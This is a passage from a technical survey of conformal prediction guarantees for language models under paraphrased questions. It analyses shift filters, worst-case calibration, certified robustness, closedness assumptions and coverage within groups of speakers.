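The main experiment again tests a change of subject, using Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro questions and building the prediction sets from sampled answers. For at least one subject, about 27% of questions had no correct sample, so the lowest error rate the method could guarantee for every subject was 28%. After calibration on psychology questions, the sets missed the correct answer to 83% of maths questions. After the filter removed the unusual questions, the sets missed the correct answer to 15% of the rest. Within a single subject, the filter made little difference. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions, with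 a 10% limit, the average miss rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4%.

The fall in the miss rate from 83% to 15% applies only to the questions the system still answered. With a cutoff of 28%, the filter can decline more than a quarter of questions even without a change of subject, and it declines the ones the model is least certain about. The remaining questions are likely to be easier, so the lower miss rate doesn't mean they are exchangeable with the calibration questions.

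A stricter version of the filter counts a calibration question only if that question's prediction set contains the correct answer. Its p-values are therefore equal or lower, so it declines at least as many questions. *SConU* claims that the false alarm rate stays below the cutoff, but the rate could reach roughly twice the cutoff if the uncounted questions also have the highest entropy. When calibrated on psychology or biology questions, this version left only single-answer prediction sets, and most miss rates were zero. This also suggests that the filter kept mainly questions that were easy for the model.

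The filter would flag a paraphrase only if it made the model much less certain, but the most harmful paraphrases can make it more certain. In the earlier worked example, the rewording that removed the correct answer from the set also lowered the entropy from 1.16 to 0.94, so the p-value would stay the same or rise, and the system would be no more likely to decline the question. A rewording that raises a question's entropy from average to somewhat above average would also pass.

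Testing many questions together would be more sensitive. If the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, their p-values should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a developer could detect a moderate shift from a few hundred unlabelled questions. A shift would be a reason to check coverage on labelled examples, but it wouldn't show whether coverage had fallen or by how much.

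### Updating the threshold during use

Users' wording can also change gradually after deployment. Adaptive conformal methods raise the threshold after a miss and lower it slightly after a success, so they need the correct answer soon after each question. Users usually don't know the answer, and a complaint about a bad set is not a reliable label. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* suggests updating its weights as unlabelled questions arrive, which would avoid the need for answers, but it leaves the method and theory to future work. The weights would still come from sentence embeddings, which may barely change when the wording does.

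## Can one guarantee cover every wording of a question?

A conformal method can guarantee, at a rate such as 90%, that the correct answer will be in the prediction set for every wording of a question, provided the developer can say in advance which wordings count. Covering a short list, such as a fixed set of prompt templates, takes only a small change to calibration. The guarantee is weaker for wordings that a rewriter produces at random, and no known method can provide it for all sentences with the same meaning.

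### From an average wording to every wording

Write B(x) for a stated collection of wordings of question x. The stronger promise, simultaneous coverage, is

P(Y ∈ C(x′) for every x′ in B(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Simultaneous coverage is the probability that a question's prediction sets contain the correct answer for every wording in the collection. Ordinary coverage concerns only one wording, drawn at random. A guarantee of simultaneous coverage would hold even if someone who knew the answer picked the wording most likely to exclude it from the set.

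Ordinary coverage doesn't imply simultaneous coverage. Suppose each question has six wordings, and the sets miss the correct answer to 10% of questions under each wording. If they miss on the same questions every time, they contain the answer under all six wordings for 90% of questions. If they never miss on the same question twice, the misses affect 60% of questions, and the figure drops to 40%. If the misses are independent, it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Real models are probably closer to 90% than to 53%, because a question that is hard in one wording tends to be hard in the others. In the earlier example, which had only two wordings, Rewriter B left coverage at 90% in each, but the sets contained the correct answer under both for only 85.5% of questions.

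### Calibrating on the highest score

A developer who can list B(x) can obtain simultaneous coverage by calibrating on the worst wording of each question. Let S be any nonconformity score, such as LAC, and define

M(x, y) = the highest value of S(x′, y) over all x′ in B(x)

The threshold q is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n calibration values M(Xᵢ, Yᵢ). When a user sends wording x′, the method computes the ordinary score S(x′, y) for that wording alone and returns every option at or below q. The proof takes three lines:

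1. The same rule produces M for every question, so exchangeable questions give exchangeable values of M, and M(X, Y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. For every x′ in B(X), S(x′, Y) ≤ M(X, Y), because M is the highest of these scores.
3. Whenever M(X, Y) ≤ q, therefore, S(x′, Y) ≤ q for every x′ in B(X), and every one of these sets contains Y.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for slightly altered images. For questions, the result requires that all wordings in B(X) have the same correct answer and that B(X) includes the user's wording.

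In the running example, suppose calibrating on the highest scores raises the threshold from 0.85 to 0.89. The correct option is then in the set under both wordings. The set for the original wording grows from two options to three, and the set for the reworded question grows from one to two. The sets still differ because the guarantee covers only the correct answer.

Calibrating on several wordings of each question adds work only before deployment. With six wordings for each of 3,000 calibration questions, the model answers 18,000 prompts before deployment and one prompt per question afterwards.

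A developer can also leave the threshold unchanged and adjust the scores at test time, giving each option the lowest score it has under any question that could have led to the received wording, x′. As Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, this requires searching the originals from which x′ is reachable, rather than B(x′), the wordings reachable from x′. The two sets are the same for a symmetric distance between images, but they differ for a rewriter that shortens questions, because shortening a short question doesn't bring back the long one. Calibrating on the highest score avoids the problem, since the developer has the original calibration questions and only needs to reword them.

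### When the wordings are a sample

A language model can reword a question in too many ways to list, so a developer can instead sample m wordings of each calibration question from the paraphrase distribution T(·|x) and use the highest of the m scores. The proof still works, but B(X) now stands for m fresh draws for the new question. With probability at least 90%, the sets for all m draws contain the correct answer. This guarantee doesn't cover wordings that T could have produced but didn't.

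The result does limit how many such wordings can fail. Suppose that for some questions, more than a share t of the wordings from T lose the correct answer. For each of these questions, m draws include at least one failure with probability above 1 − (1−t)ᵐ. Since draws with a failure occur for at most a share α of questions overall,

share of questions that fail on more than t of their wordings ≤ α / (1 − (1−t)ᵐ)

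With α = 0.10 and six sampled wordings per question, up to 21% of questions could fail on more than 10% of their wordings. With 50 sampled wordings, that limit falls to 10.1%, but up to 25% of questions could still fail on more than 1% of their wordings. Adding samples lowers these limits but never guarantees coverage of every wording, so someone who searches for a rare harmful phrasing may find one.

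Faulty paraphrases are more damaging here than in an average. If each paraphrase independently has a 2% chance of changing the question's meaning, 11.4% of questions with six paraphrases will have at least one faulty one. Only 10% of calibration questions can lie above the threshold, so faulty paraphrases could determine the threshold and push it close to the maximum score. The sets would then include almost every option.

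### The PA worst-case score

The third version of the PA score by Xin and colleagues also uses a maximum, but does so at test time too. It keeps an option's highest score over the six paraphrases instead of the average. An option enters the set only if it passes under all six, so the set is the intersection of six single-wording sets.

This score doesn't guarantee simultaneous coverage across the wordings that users send. If a second user phrases the question differently, the method generates six new paraphrases and returns a different intersection, which may not contain the correct answer. When only the test questions are reworded, the score also requires paraphrases of a paraphrase to have the same distribution as paraphrases of the original. Calibration on the highest score doesn't need that assumption if users' wordings come from the same rewriter, because the received wording is then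 itself a draw from T(·|x).

Xin and colleagues compared the worst-case score with the mean score over their seven datasets, using quasi-conditional thresholds:

| Setting | Mean score, coverage | Worst-case score, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No rewording | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Test-only rewording | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| Full rewording | 90.7% | 90.9% |

The worst-case sets were about 5% to 15% larger, averaging 2.0 to 2.2 options versus 1.9 to 2.0. The coverage figures are ordinary ones, based on one reworded version of each test question, so the 93.0% doesn't measure how often the correct answer would stay in the set across several rewordings.

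The worst-case score had a clear advantage only when the test questions alone were reworded. When calibration and test questions match, calibration brings coverage close to the target with any score, and taking a maximum mostly raises both the scores and the threshold. The extra 2.9 points may have arisen because paraphrases of a reworded question agree with each other more than paraphrases of the original do. The highest of six similar scores tends to be lower than the highest of six scattered ones, so more answers would fall below a threshold set on original questions. If so, the margin depends on this rewriter and could disappear or reverse with one whose outputs vary more.

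### How a bound works for images

Most research on guarantees for every version of an input concerns images. It usually assumes an attacker who can change the pixel values by at most δ in straight-line (ℓ₂) distance. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, found that such attacks reduced the coverage of LAC from 90% to between 27% and 38% on three image datasets. Rewording reduced coverage far less, but Xin and colleagues' rewriter wasn't designed to make the model fail.

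An image has too many altered versions within distance δ to check one by one, so Gendler and colleagues bound the highest score instead. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and average the scores of these copies. When δ is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the original and the altered image come from nearly the same distribution, so their averages can't differ much, however erratic the network is. For a base score between 0 and 1, define

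S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + noise, y))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An alteration of size δ then changes S̃ by at most δ/σ. Adding δ/σ to the threshold therefore keeps the correct answer in the set whenever it would have been there for the original image. With σ = 2δ, the choice Gendler and colleagues recommend, a threshold of 0.85 on the averaged score rises to about 0.94.

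Even without the higher threshold, averaging restored coverage under attack to between 87% and 88%. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, averaging the model's own probabilities over six paraphrases had the opposite effect. This may be because the noise around two nearby images overlaps by construction, while the paraphrases of a question need not overlap with those of its rewording.

The formal guarantee was incomplete because the bound applies to the exact average, which a program can only estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng corrected for this error in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), but the correction made the prediction sets much larger. Jeary and colleagues compared it with their own method, which uses neural-network verification. A verifier calculates limits on the network's output for all images within distance δ,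 for example by tracking the range of possible values through each layer. The table gives coverage under attack and average set size for a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.72 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Smoothing, corrected for sampling | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
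| The same, with rescaled scores | 98.3%, 8.36 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verification at test time | 98.6%, 4.45 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| Verification during calibration | 99.5%, 5.02 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

These attacks were mild, and ordinary conformal prediction lost only one to two points of coverage, about as much as in many of the rewording experiments. The verified methods needed sets 1.9 to 3.5 times as large to guard against every attack of that size. Loose bounds explain part of this increase, since coverage ended up well above 90%. Jeary and colleagues expect exact verification to become infeasible for large networks and approximate verification to become too loose. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger than the image classifiers they tested.

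Later work reduced the number of noisy copies that smoothing needs. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, accepts a label if a large enough share of noisy copies pass a cutoff, instead of averaging their scores. The share that pass is easier to estimate precisely than an average of arbitrary scores, so about 150 noisy copies per image are enough on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods could need around 10,000. The same bound also applies to all images. If calibration requires 90% of copies to pass and δ/σ is 0.5, lowering the requirement to about 78% covers every permitted alteration. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of copies to one and reports robust coverage on CIFAR-10 under attack.

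### Covering most versions instead of all

*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the guarantee, requiring the set to contain the correct answer with 90% probability over the random choice of image, label and perturbation together. Applied to wording, this is average coverage under full rewording. But the paper's algorithm, aPRCP, achieves it through an intermediate condition that is more informative about individual inputs.

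The algorithm perturbs each calibration image m times and finds a score high enough to include most of the copies. It then sets the threshold so that most images meet this condition. With a 90% target, a developer could require that, for 95% of images, the prediction sets contain the correct answer for at least 94.7% of the perturbed copies. Since 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90, average coverage is at least 90%. Requiring 100% of copies on 90% of images is the same as calibrating on each image's highest score. For questions, the 95% setting would tolerate a few faulty paraphrases without raising the threshold, but it needs more than six paraphrases per question, because at least 94.7% of six means all six.

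Under random perturbations, Gendler and colleagues' method with the APS score returned about 30 labels per image on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. Ghosh and colleagues report that aPRCP returned about 20 fewer labels on average while keeping coverage close to 90%. aPRCP also needs no noisy copies of the image at test time.

Ghosh and colleagues extend the theorem to perturbations whose distribution changes after calibration. If the distributions during and after calibration differ by at most d, a measure they compare to the distances used in domain-shift research, the required share of copies rises by d. In the example, the share starts at 94.7% and can't exceed 100%, so d can be at most 5.3%. Two human or machine rewriters rarely produce the same sentence, so their distributions of wordings would usually differ by much more.

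### Why "same meaning" gives no usable boundary

Distance suits images because anyone can compute whether an altered image is within δ of the original, and a small enough change is invisible, so the correct label stays the same. Distance also fits the mathematics. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that, when nothing else is known about a classifier, Gaussian smoothing protects it against exactly those alterations within a certain ℓ₂ distance of the original.

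The closest equivalent for text is the number of changed words, known as the Hamming distance. It is easy to compute but a poor measure of meaning. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city serves as France's capital?" each have six words and differ in every position, so their distance is the maximum possible. "What is the capital of Finland?" is one word away from the first question but has a different answer. Allowing only synonym substitutions rules out swapping France for Finland, but it also excludes most ordinary paraphrases, which change the order and number of words.

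A developer could define B(x) as all sentences that a particular judge, human or machine, accepts as having the same meaning as x. This would determine whether a sentence belongs to B(x), but it wouldn't provide a list of the members or an upper bound on their scores.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, show how far word substitution can go. Their method certifies that a language model's classification of a text stays the same when an attacker changes up to d words. A language model first cuts the text to a fixed number of important words. The program then makes many copies, each of which keeps s of the n remaining words and replaces the rest with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted, and the classifier's most frequent answer wins. The certificate uses

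Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. This is the probability that a copy keeps at least one of the changed words. The winning label is safe if its share of the vote leads every other label's by more than 2γΔ, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the replacements preserve meaning.

With ten words, two of them kept, and γ = 1, certifying one changed word requires a lead of 40 percentage points, and certifying two requires 76 points. Three can't be certified, because the lead would have to exceed 100 points. Δ also assumes that a changed word doesn't affect copies that don't keep it. That is true if the program hides the word completely, but if the program substitutes a synonym, the synonym depends on the word it replaces. Since γ can only shrink the bound, the certificate may be too optimistic.

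The certificate applies to the shortened text and to one predicted label, which may be wrong. It guarantees nothing about prediction sets, conformal coverage or free paraphrase. It can also be unclear whether a substitution preserves meaning. Wang, Jin and colleagues describe a model whose label for an airline's response changes from positive to mixed when "polite" replaces "thoughtful". They treat the substitution as harmless and the new label as an error, but many readers would consider "polite" fainter praise.

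A similar bound could in principle support a conformal guarantee against word substitution. An option's share of the vote would serve as the score, and the developer would lower the required share by γΔ. In the example with ten words, one substitution lowers the required share by 20 percentage points. If ordinary calibration admitted options with at least 15% of the vote, the required share would fall below zero and every set would contain every option. Keeping one word in 20 would reduce the adjustment to five points, but the votes would come from texts in which synonyms had replaced 19 of every 20 words.

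## What invariance does coverage need?

Rewording leaves average coverage unchanged if the share of true-label scores at or below the threshold stays the same, even if individual scores and prediction sets change. Xin and colleagues prove their guarantee for reworded test questions under a much stronger assumption, distributional closedness, but their results suggest that their rewriting programs don't satisfy it. Average coverage may also be too weak a goal, because it allows two people who word the same question differently to get different sets, and one group of speakers to get worse coverage than another.

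### Five conditions

The table lists five things that could stay the same when someone rewords a question and the threshold is fixed.

| Condition | What stays the same | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | every option's score, under every wording | identical sets, equal score distributions, equal shares |
| Identical sets | the prediction set, under every wording | equal shares |
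| Closedness | the distribution of paraphrases, whether the rewriter starts from the original or from a paraphrase of it | equal score distributions and equal shares, but only for scores computed entirely from generated paraphrases |
| Equal score distributions | the distribution of true-label scores over all questions | equal shares at every threshold |
| Equal shares | the share of true-label scores at or below the threshold in use | none of the others |

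Coverage at a fixed threshold is the share of true-label scores at or below it, so "equal shares" and "unchanged coverage" are the same condition. None of the other four conditions is necessary for coverage to stay the same. Keeping coverage at 90% or more is a weaker requirement, because the share may also rise.

Simple examples show how these conditions differ. Suppose two questions have true-label scores of 0.60 and 0.90, and rewording swaps them. The score distribution stays the same, but with a threshold of 0.85, one set loses the correct answer and the other gains it. A rewording could also raise many true-label scores from 0.20 to 0.70 without changing any set. Closedness depends only on the rewriter. LAC scores can shift even under a closed rewriter because they depend directly on the user's wording, while a score that ignores the question is the same for every wording under any rewriter.

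Equal shares at one threshold do not guarantee equal shares at another. In the earlier example of Rewriter A, coverage fell by 4.5 points at the threshold for a 90% target. At a threshold of 0.50, which covered 60% of the original questions, it would have fallen by 10 points. A developer who wants coverage to hold at every target rate therefore needs original and rewritten questions to have the same score distribution.

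Checking for equal shares requires reworded questions with known answers. Closedness is attractive because a developer could in principle establish it by studying the rewriter, without knowing any answers.

### Why closedness is enough for some scores

Closedness means that T(·|x′) = T(·|x) for almost every paraphrase x′ that the rewriter can produce from x. The proof that this preserves coverage compares what happens to a question in calibration and in testing:

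1. In calibration, the program receives the original question x and draws six paraphrases from T(·|x).
2. In testing, it receives only the user's version x′ and draws six paraphrases from T(·|x′).
3. By closedness, these two distributions are the same. Whichever x′ the user sends, the six paraphrases have the same joint distribution as in calibration.
4. Rewording leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the six paraphrases together with the correct answer also have the same distribution as in calibration. The score is a fixed function of these, so the test score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, and the usual rank argument applies.

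The last step requires a score that depends on the user's wording only through the generated paraphrases. The mean and worst-case PA scores meet this requirement, but the weighted score doesn't, because its weights depend on the distance between each paraphrase and the user's wording. Xin and colleagues note that the weighted score needs an additional assumption.

The third step needs the two distributions to match for each x′, not just on average over x′. Suppose a rewriter turns a question into wording A or wording B with equal probability, but returns A or B unchanged when it receives one of them. A single paraphrase of the reworded question is then equally likely to be A or B, just like a single paraphrase of the original. But six paraphrases of the original usually include both A and B, while six paraphrases of the reworded question are all the same.

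This difference can lower coverage. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30 under A and 0.02 under B, and the set includes every option whose average probability is at least 0.10. For the original question, the average reaches 0.10 if at least two of the six paraphrases are A, which has a probability of 57/64, or 89%. For the reworded question, it reaches 0.10 only if the user's version was A, which has a probability of 50%. With a single paraphrase instead of six, coverage would be 50% in both cases, so averaging can create a loss that a single paraphrase wouldn't.

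### Which rewriters are closed?

A rewriter with one fixed output for each meaning is closed. If it turns every wording of the question about France into "Capital of France?", it also leaves that wording unchanged. All six paraphrases then become identical, so every user gets the same scores and prediction sets.

A rewriter that shortens its input at every pass is not closed. Suppose it cuts a patient's history from 60 words to 30, and a second pass cuts it to 15. Calibration uses the 30-word paraphrases and testing uses the 15-word ones. If the second pass often removes a decisive symptom, correct answers will tend to get higher scores in testing than in calibration, and coverage will fall. Something similar probably happens in the experiments of Xin and colleagues. Their program reduces each test question to a single sentence before passing it to the paraphrase generator used by the score,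 but in calibration the generator receives the full question.

Even a rewriter that preserves meaning perfectly fails the exact condition if it never returns its input. Suppose it turns x into x′ 10% of the time. Closedness would require it to turn x′ into x′ equally often, but it never does. Xin and colleagues' generator has this problem because it discards any paraphrase identical to the question it received. The resulting difference is small when a question has thousands of plausible paraphrases and larger when it has only a few.

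Repeated paraphrasing also provides evidence against closedness. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had language models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase each result in turn, for 15 rounds. Under closedness, each round would be a fresh draw from the same distribution, so a text would be no more similar to the one two rounds earlier than to the one just before it. Instead, the models tended to alternate between two groups of similar sentences. With GPT-4o-mini and a prompt that asked for varied grammar, the normalised edit distance (roughly the share of characters that differ) was 0.33 between texts two rounds apart and 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

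The alternation persisted when Wang, Li and colleagues switched between prompts or between models from round to round. They usually passed on the most probable of ten candidates, which is more repetitive than ordinary sampling. The alternation was weaker when they passed on a randomly chosen candidate instead. They also found that the paraphrases available at each round became less varied. This fits the suggestion in an earlier section that paraphrases of a reworded question agree with each other more than paraphrases of the original do. These results don't show that an answering model's scores would change, since two different groups of sentences can produce the same scores.

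In practice, there are two rewriters, the user (or a program upstream of the model) and the score's internal generator, T*. Calibration scores depend on T*(·|x) and test scores on T*(·|x′), where x′ comes from the user. The guarantee therefore requires T* to respond to originals and users' rewordings in the same way. It is not enough for each rewriter to be closed on its own. If users' rewordings are more clipped than the originals and T* keeps the style of its input, its paraphrases will also be more clipped in testing than in calibration.

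Both rewriters in the main experiments were Qwen3-8B. The one that produced the test questions used seven templates at a sampling temperature of 0.7, while the internal generator used one fixed prompt at 1.1. Real users may phrase questions differently from both, and nobody can verify the condition for them without examples of their wording. With pairs of original and user wordings, a developer could generate paraphrases of each and compare the resulting scores for all options. This check doesn't require an answer key.

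### A test of the assumption

The proof doesn't use the trained classifier, so any score computed only from the internal paraphrases has the same guarantee. This includes SPUQ-adapt, Xin and colleagues' name for the plain average of the model's own probabilities. If closedness held, SPUQ-adapt would keep 90% coverage when only the test questions are reworded.

The argument works only if the average leaves out the user's own wording, as the PA score does. The formula that Xin and colleagues give for the raw average sums over the same generated paraphrases, so the theorem applies to both scores unless the code departs from the formula.

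Yet the raw average lost coverage on all seven datasets. On MedQA it covered 81.83%, about ten standard deviations below the target, which chance can't plausibly explain. Closedness must therefore have failed in this pipeline, so the theorem can't explain why the PA score stayed near 90% on most of the same questions. A better explanation is that the classifier's outputs differ less between the two kinds of paraphrase, but this is an observation that might not hold for other datasets and rewriters. Xin and colleagues call exact closedness an idealisation and say that they don't establish it for their implementation.

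### How much can an approximate version promise?

A weaker assumption allows the two paraphrase distributions to differ a little. Let ε be an upper limit on their total variation distance, averaged over the rewordings x′ of a question:

average over x′ of d(T(·|x′), T(·|x)) ≤ ε

With m internal paraphrases, Xin and colleagues show that

|coverage on reworded questions − coverage on original questions| ≤ mε

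Draws from two distributions at total variation distance d can be paired so that they differ with probability d. If the calibration and test paraphrases differ with probability ε at each of six draws, the probability that at least one pair differs is at most 6ε. If no pair differs, the scores are the same.

With six paraphrases and ε = 0.05, the bound allows coverage to change by 30 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 60% coverage. The exact probability that at least one of six independent pairs differs, 1 − 0.95⁶, lowers the allowed change to 26.5 points. Either way, adding paraphrases weakens the bound, although Xin and colleagues add them to make the score steadier. If the rewriter never returns its input, a question with ten equally likely paraphrases has ε of at least 0.10, and the bound then allows a change of 60 points.

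The bound also gives the smallest deviation that could account for the observed losses. The raw average lost 8.1 points on MedQA, so ε was at least 8.1/6, or about 1.4 points, ignoring sampling error. The true value is probably much larger.

The bound is loose mainly because it measures differences between texts, and very different sentences can produce similar scores. Computing scores from the texts can't increase the total variation distance, because identical texts get identical scores, and it can reduce the distance when different texts get the same score.

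### What happens at the threshold

Xin and colleagues also measured the differences in scores directly. They trained the classifier and fixed the threshold on original questions, using the calibration questions for the threshold, and then scored the same test questions before and after rewording. The table gives averages over three random seeds for Qwen3-8B with the mean PA score, and its last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

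| Dataset | Coverage on reworded questions | Change at the threshold in use (points) | Largest gap at any threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5% | −4.5 | 5.9 |
| CosmosQA | 89.1% | −1.1 | 5.2 |
| HellaSwag | 89.5% | −0.5 | 8.4 |
| HaluDial | 87.6% | −2.7 | 13.5 |
| HaluSum | 93.1% | +2.9 | 8.5 |

The largest gap was above five points on every dataset. With 3,000 test questions, two samples from the same distribution would rarely differ by more than 3.5 points, so the distribution of true-label scores changed. This result, from the PA score itself, is further evidence against closedness. Coverage on HellaSwag still hardly changed, because the changes in scores occurred mostly away from the threshold.

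The overall shift is a poor guide to the change in coverage. HaluDial had by far the larger gap, but MMLU lost more coverage because most of its shift occurred near the threshold. Across the five averages in the table, the correlation between the largest gap and the size of the coverage change is about 0.02. Five points are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they give no evidence that a developer could predict the coverage loss from the overall shift.

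Xin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.983 between the change at the threshold and the deviation of coverage from 90%, over 15 combinations of dataset and seed. The two quantities had to agree closely, because the deviation equals the change at the threshold plus the amount by which coverage on the original questions missed 90%, and calibration keeps that amount small. The correlation confirms that the calculation is consistent, but it isn't independent evidence that the threshold measure predicts anything.

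### Should every wording get the same set?

Equal shares would satisfy an organisation that counts misses, but a user might reasonably want more. If a doctor and a nurse ask the same question in different words and get different lists, phrasing has determined whether some answer appears. A user who dislikes a list can also rephrase the question until a preferred answer appears. Calibration on the highest score, described in the previous section, puts the correct answer in the set under every listed wording, but the wrong options can still vary with the wording.

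Getting the same prediction set for every wording of a question is worthwhile when coverage and set size stay about the same. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a method that always returns all six options has it, and identical sets can omit the correct answer for every wording. One way to get consistency is to convert each wording into a standard one before the model answers.

Researchers have tried this for images and call it canonicalization. In *CP$^2$*, van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025) trained a small network to estimate how far an image had been rotated. They used the estimate to turn the image back, then passed it to an unchanged classifier. The table gives the average number of labels per prediction set on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, at a 95% coverage target, with calibration and test images rotated in the same way.

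| Images | No correction | Network trained for 4 rotations | Network trained for 8 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 6.2 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| 4 possible rotations | 55.1 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| 8 possible rotations | 61.4 | 32.6 | 11.3 |

Coverage was between 94.8% and 96.5% in all nine cases, so the benefit was smaller prediction sets, although the sets for upright images were larger. A network trained for too few rotations tripled the set size but maintained coverage, because it made the same mistakes during calibration. In a separate test, van der Linden and colleagues introduced angles after calibration that the network had not learned, and coverage broke down as these became more common. Giving more weight to calibration images with similar estimated rotations delayed the breakdown but made the sets larger.

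### Is paraphrase a symmetry?

Rotations form a mathematical group because doing nothing counts as a rotation, two rotations in a row make another rotation, and every rotation can be undone by another. Ordinary conformal prediction relies on one group, the reorderings of the examples. Dobriban and Yu's *SymmPI* (2023) extends conformal prediction to data whose distribution stays the same under any other group, such as rotations. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026), by Shen and Yu, strengthens SymmPI's average guarantee to one that nearly holds for particular kinds of case.

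Paraphrasing fits this framework badly because it can lose information. For example, one question might ask for a blood-pressure drug that doesn't slow the heart, and another for one that doesn't cause a cough. A careless rewriter could shorten both to "Which drug lowers blood pressure?" No inverse can recover the original from that sentence, because it could have come from either question, and the two have different answers.

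Closedness has the same weakness because it sorts questions into classes with no overlap. If two questions share a single possible paraphrase x′, even a faulty one, then T(·|x′) must equal the paraphrase distributions of both. Those distributions must then be identical, which puts both questions in the same class. A score built only from paraphrases therefore can't distinguish the two drug questions.

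Everyday paraphrase is also less transitive than this requires. Each small rewording may be acceptable even though the final text differs in meaning from the original. If each pass has an independent 2% chance of changing the meaning, 26% of texts will have changed at least once after 15 passes. A theory of approximate symmetry would help, but it may be hard to adapt one from existing work. According to *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026), which studies predictions about pairs of items, one set of results on approximate invariance relies on conditions that don't apply to conformal prediction.

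A weaker symmetry holds if a rewriter produces several wordings of each question independently. Shuffling the wordings within a question then leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Shen and Yu's method covers hierarchical data, which have this kind of structure. The original wording usually can't be included in the shuffle because it comes from a different source, so this symmetry would help more with full rewording than with test-only rewording.

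Canonicalization needs a program that gives the same output for all wordings of a question and different outputs for questions with different answers, but it doesn't strictly need a group. Such a program seems feasible for a narrow service that turns requests into database queries such as "capital, France". For a patient's history, though, a language model would have to select the details that matter before the answer was known.

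### When the wording is evidence

Treating all wordings alike loses useful information if the wording gives information about the answer. "How many millilitres are in a pint?" and "How many milliliters are in a pint?" differ only in spelling, and most people would call them the same question. The first writer is probably using British spelling and wants 568, while the second is probably American and wants 473. A method that removes spelling differences has to return both numbers to both people or give one of them the wrong answer. A model that uses the spelling could often return a single number to each.

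The experiments with reworded benchmarks can't detect this drawback. Their answer key is fixed first, and a program then rewords each question without access to the answer, so the new wording carries no extra information about the answer. The proof from closedness makes the same assumption. But when people write their own questions, their wording can depend on facts they don't state, such as where they live or how much they already know.

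A defender of invariance could reply that the two pint questions have different meanings, because the country is part of what each person is asking. This is reasonable, but it makes "same meaning" depend on the speaker as well as the sentence, so a rewriter that sees only the sentence can't apply that definition.

Differences between sets can also reflect differences in reliability. If a model understands one dialect less well, its speakers can see this from their larger sets. Forcing the sets to match would either enlarge everyone's or leave the dialect speakers with too little coverage. Larger sets are still a worse service, and calibration alone can't fix that. Zeng and colleagues use a related kind of variation when they rank options by how consistently each scores well across phrasings, but that is information about the model's reliability, not about what the user meant.

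### Coverage within groups of speakers

Average coverage can be 90% even when coverage for one group is much lower, as in the earlier example of doctors and patients. Non-native speakers could be such a group.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each question in each wording. Xin and colleagues cite proofs by Vladimir Vovk and by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues that no method can guarantee this from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. Almost every new question is absent from the calibration set, so without assumptions, any of its six options could be correct and the calibration data would look the same. A method could therefore guarantee 90% coverage for that question only by including each option at least 90% of the time. Its sets would then contain at least 5.4 options on average and give the user almost no information.

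Guarantees for groups of questions are a compromise. In the quasi-conditional method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, the threshold is a sum of contributions from features the developer chooses, such as "medical question" or "non-native speaker". For a 90% target, the method fits these contributions to the calibration scores with a penalty nine times as heavy for a score above the threshold as for one the same distance below. As a result, for each feature, about 90% of scores are at or below the threshold. Groups may overlap, so a medical question from a non-native speaker counts towards both.

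For K groups of equal size that don't overlap, the method guarantees at least 90% coverage in each. If scores have no ties, coverage in each group is also at most 90% plus K²/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration questions. With 3,000 calibration questions, the extra term is 0.8 points for five groups and 13.3 points for 20 groups, which puts the upper limit for 20 groups above 100%, where it rules nothing out. Like the ordinary guarantee, these limits apply to coverage averaged over calibration sets.

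The results given earlier for clusters of questions with similar meanings come from this method, with only the test questions reworded. Xin and colleagues pooled runs with 5, 7, 10 and 20 clusters, so the total of 168 clusters counts the same questions several times. Average coverage with the PA score was 89.6% in the smallest third of clusters, 90.3% in the middle third and 90.6% in the largest third.

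They also computed a 95% confidence interval for each cluster's coverage. Of the 78 clusters with observed coverage from 85% up to 90%, 67 had an interval that included 90%. None of the 13 clusters below 85% did. In total, 24 of the 168 intervals lay entirely below 90%. Random variation in the test questions alone would produce about four. The random choice of calibration questions explains part of the excess, and the rest may come from rewording or from clusters of unusually hard questions.

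With 20 clusters, coverage per cluster differed from 90% by the following average amounts, in points:

| Dataset | LAC | APS | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| HaluDial | 7.9 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

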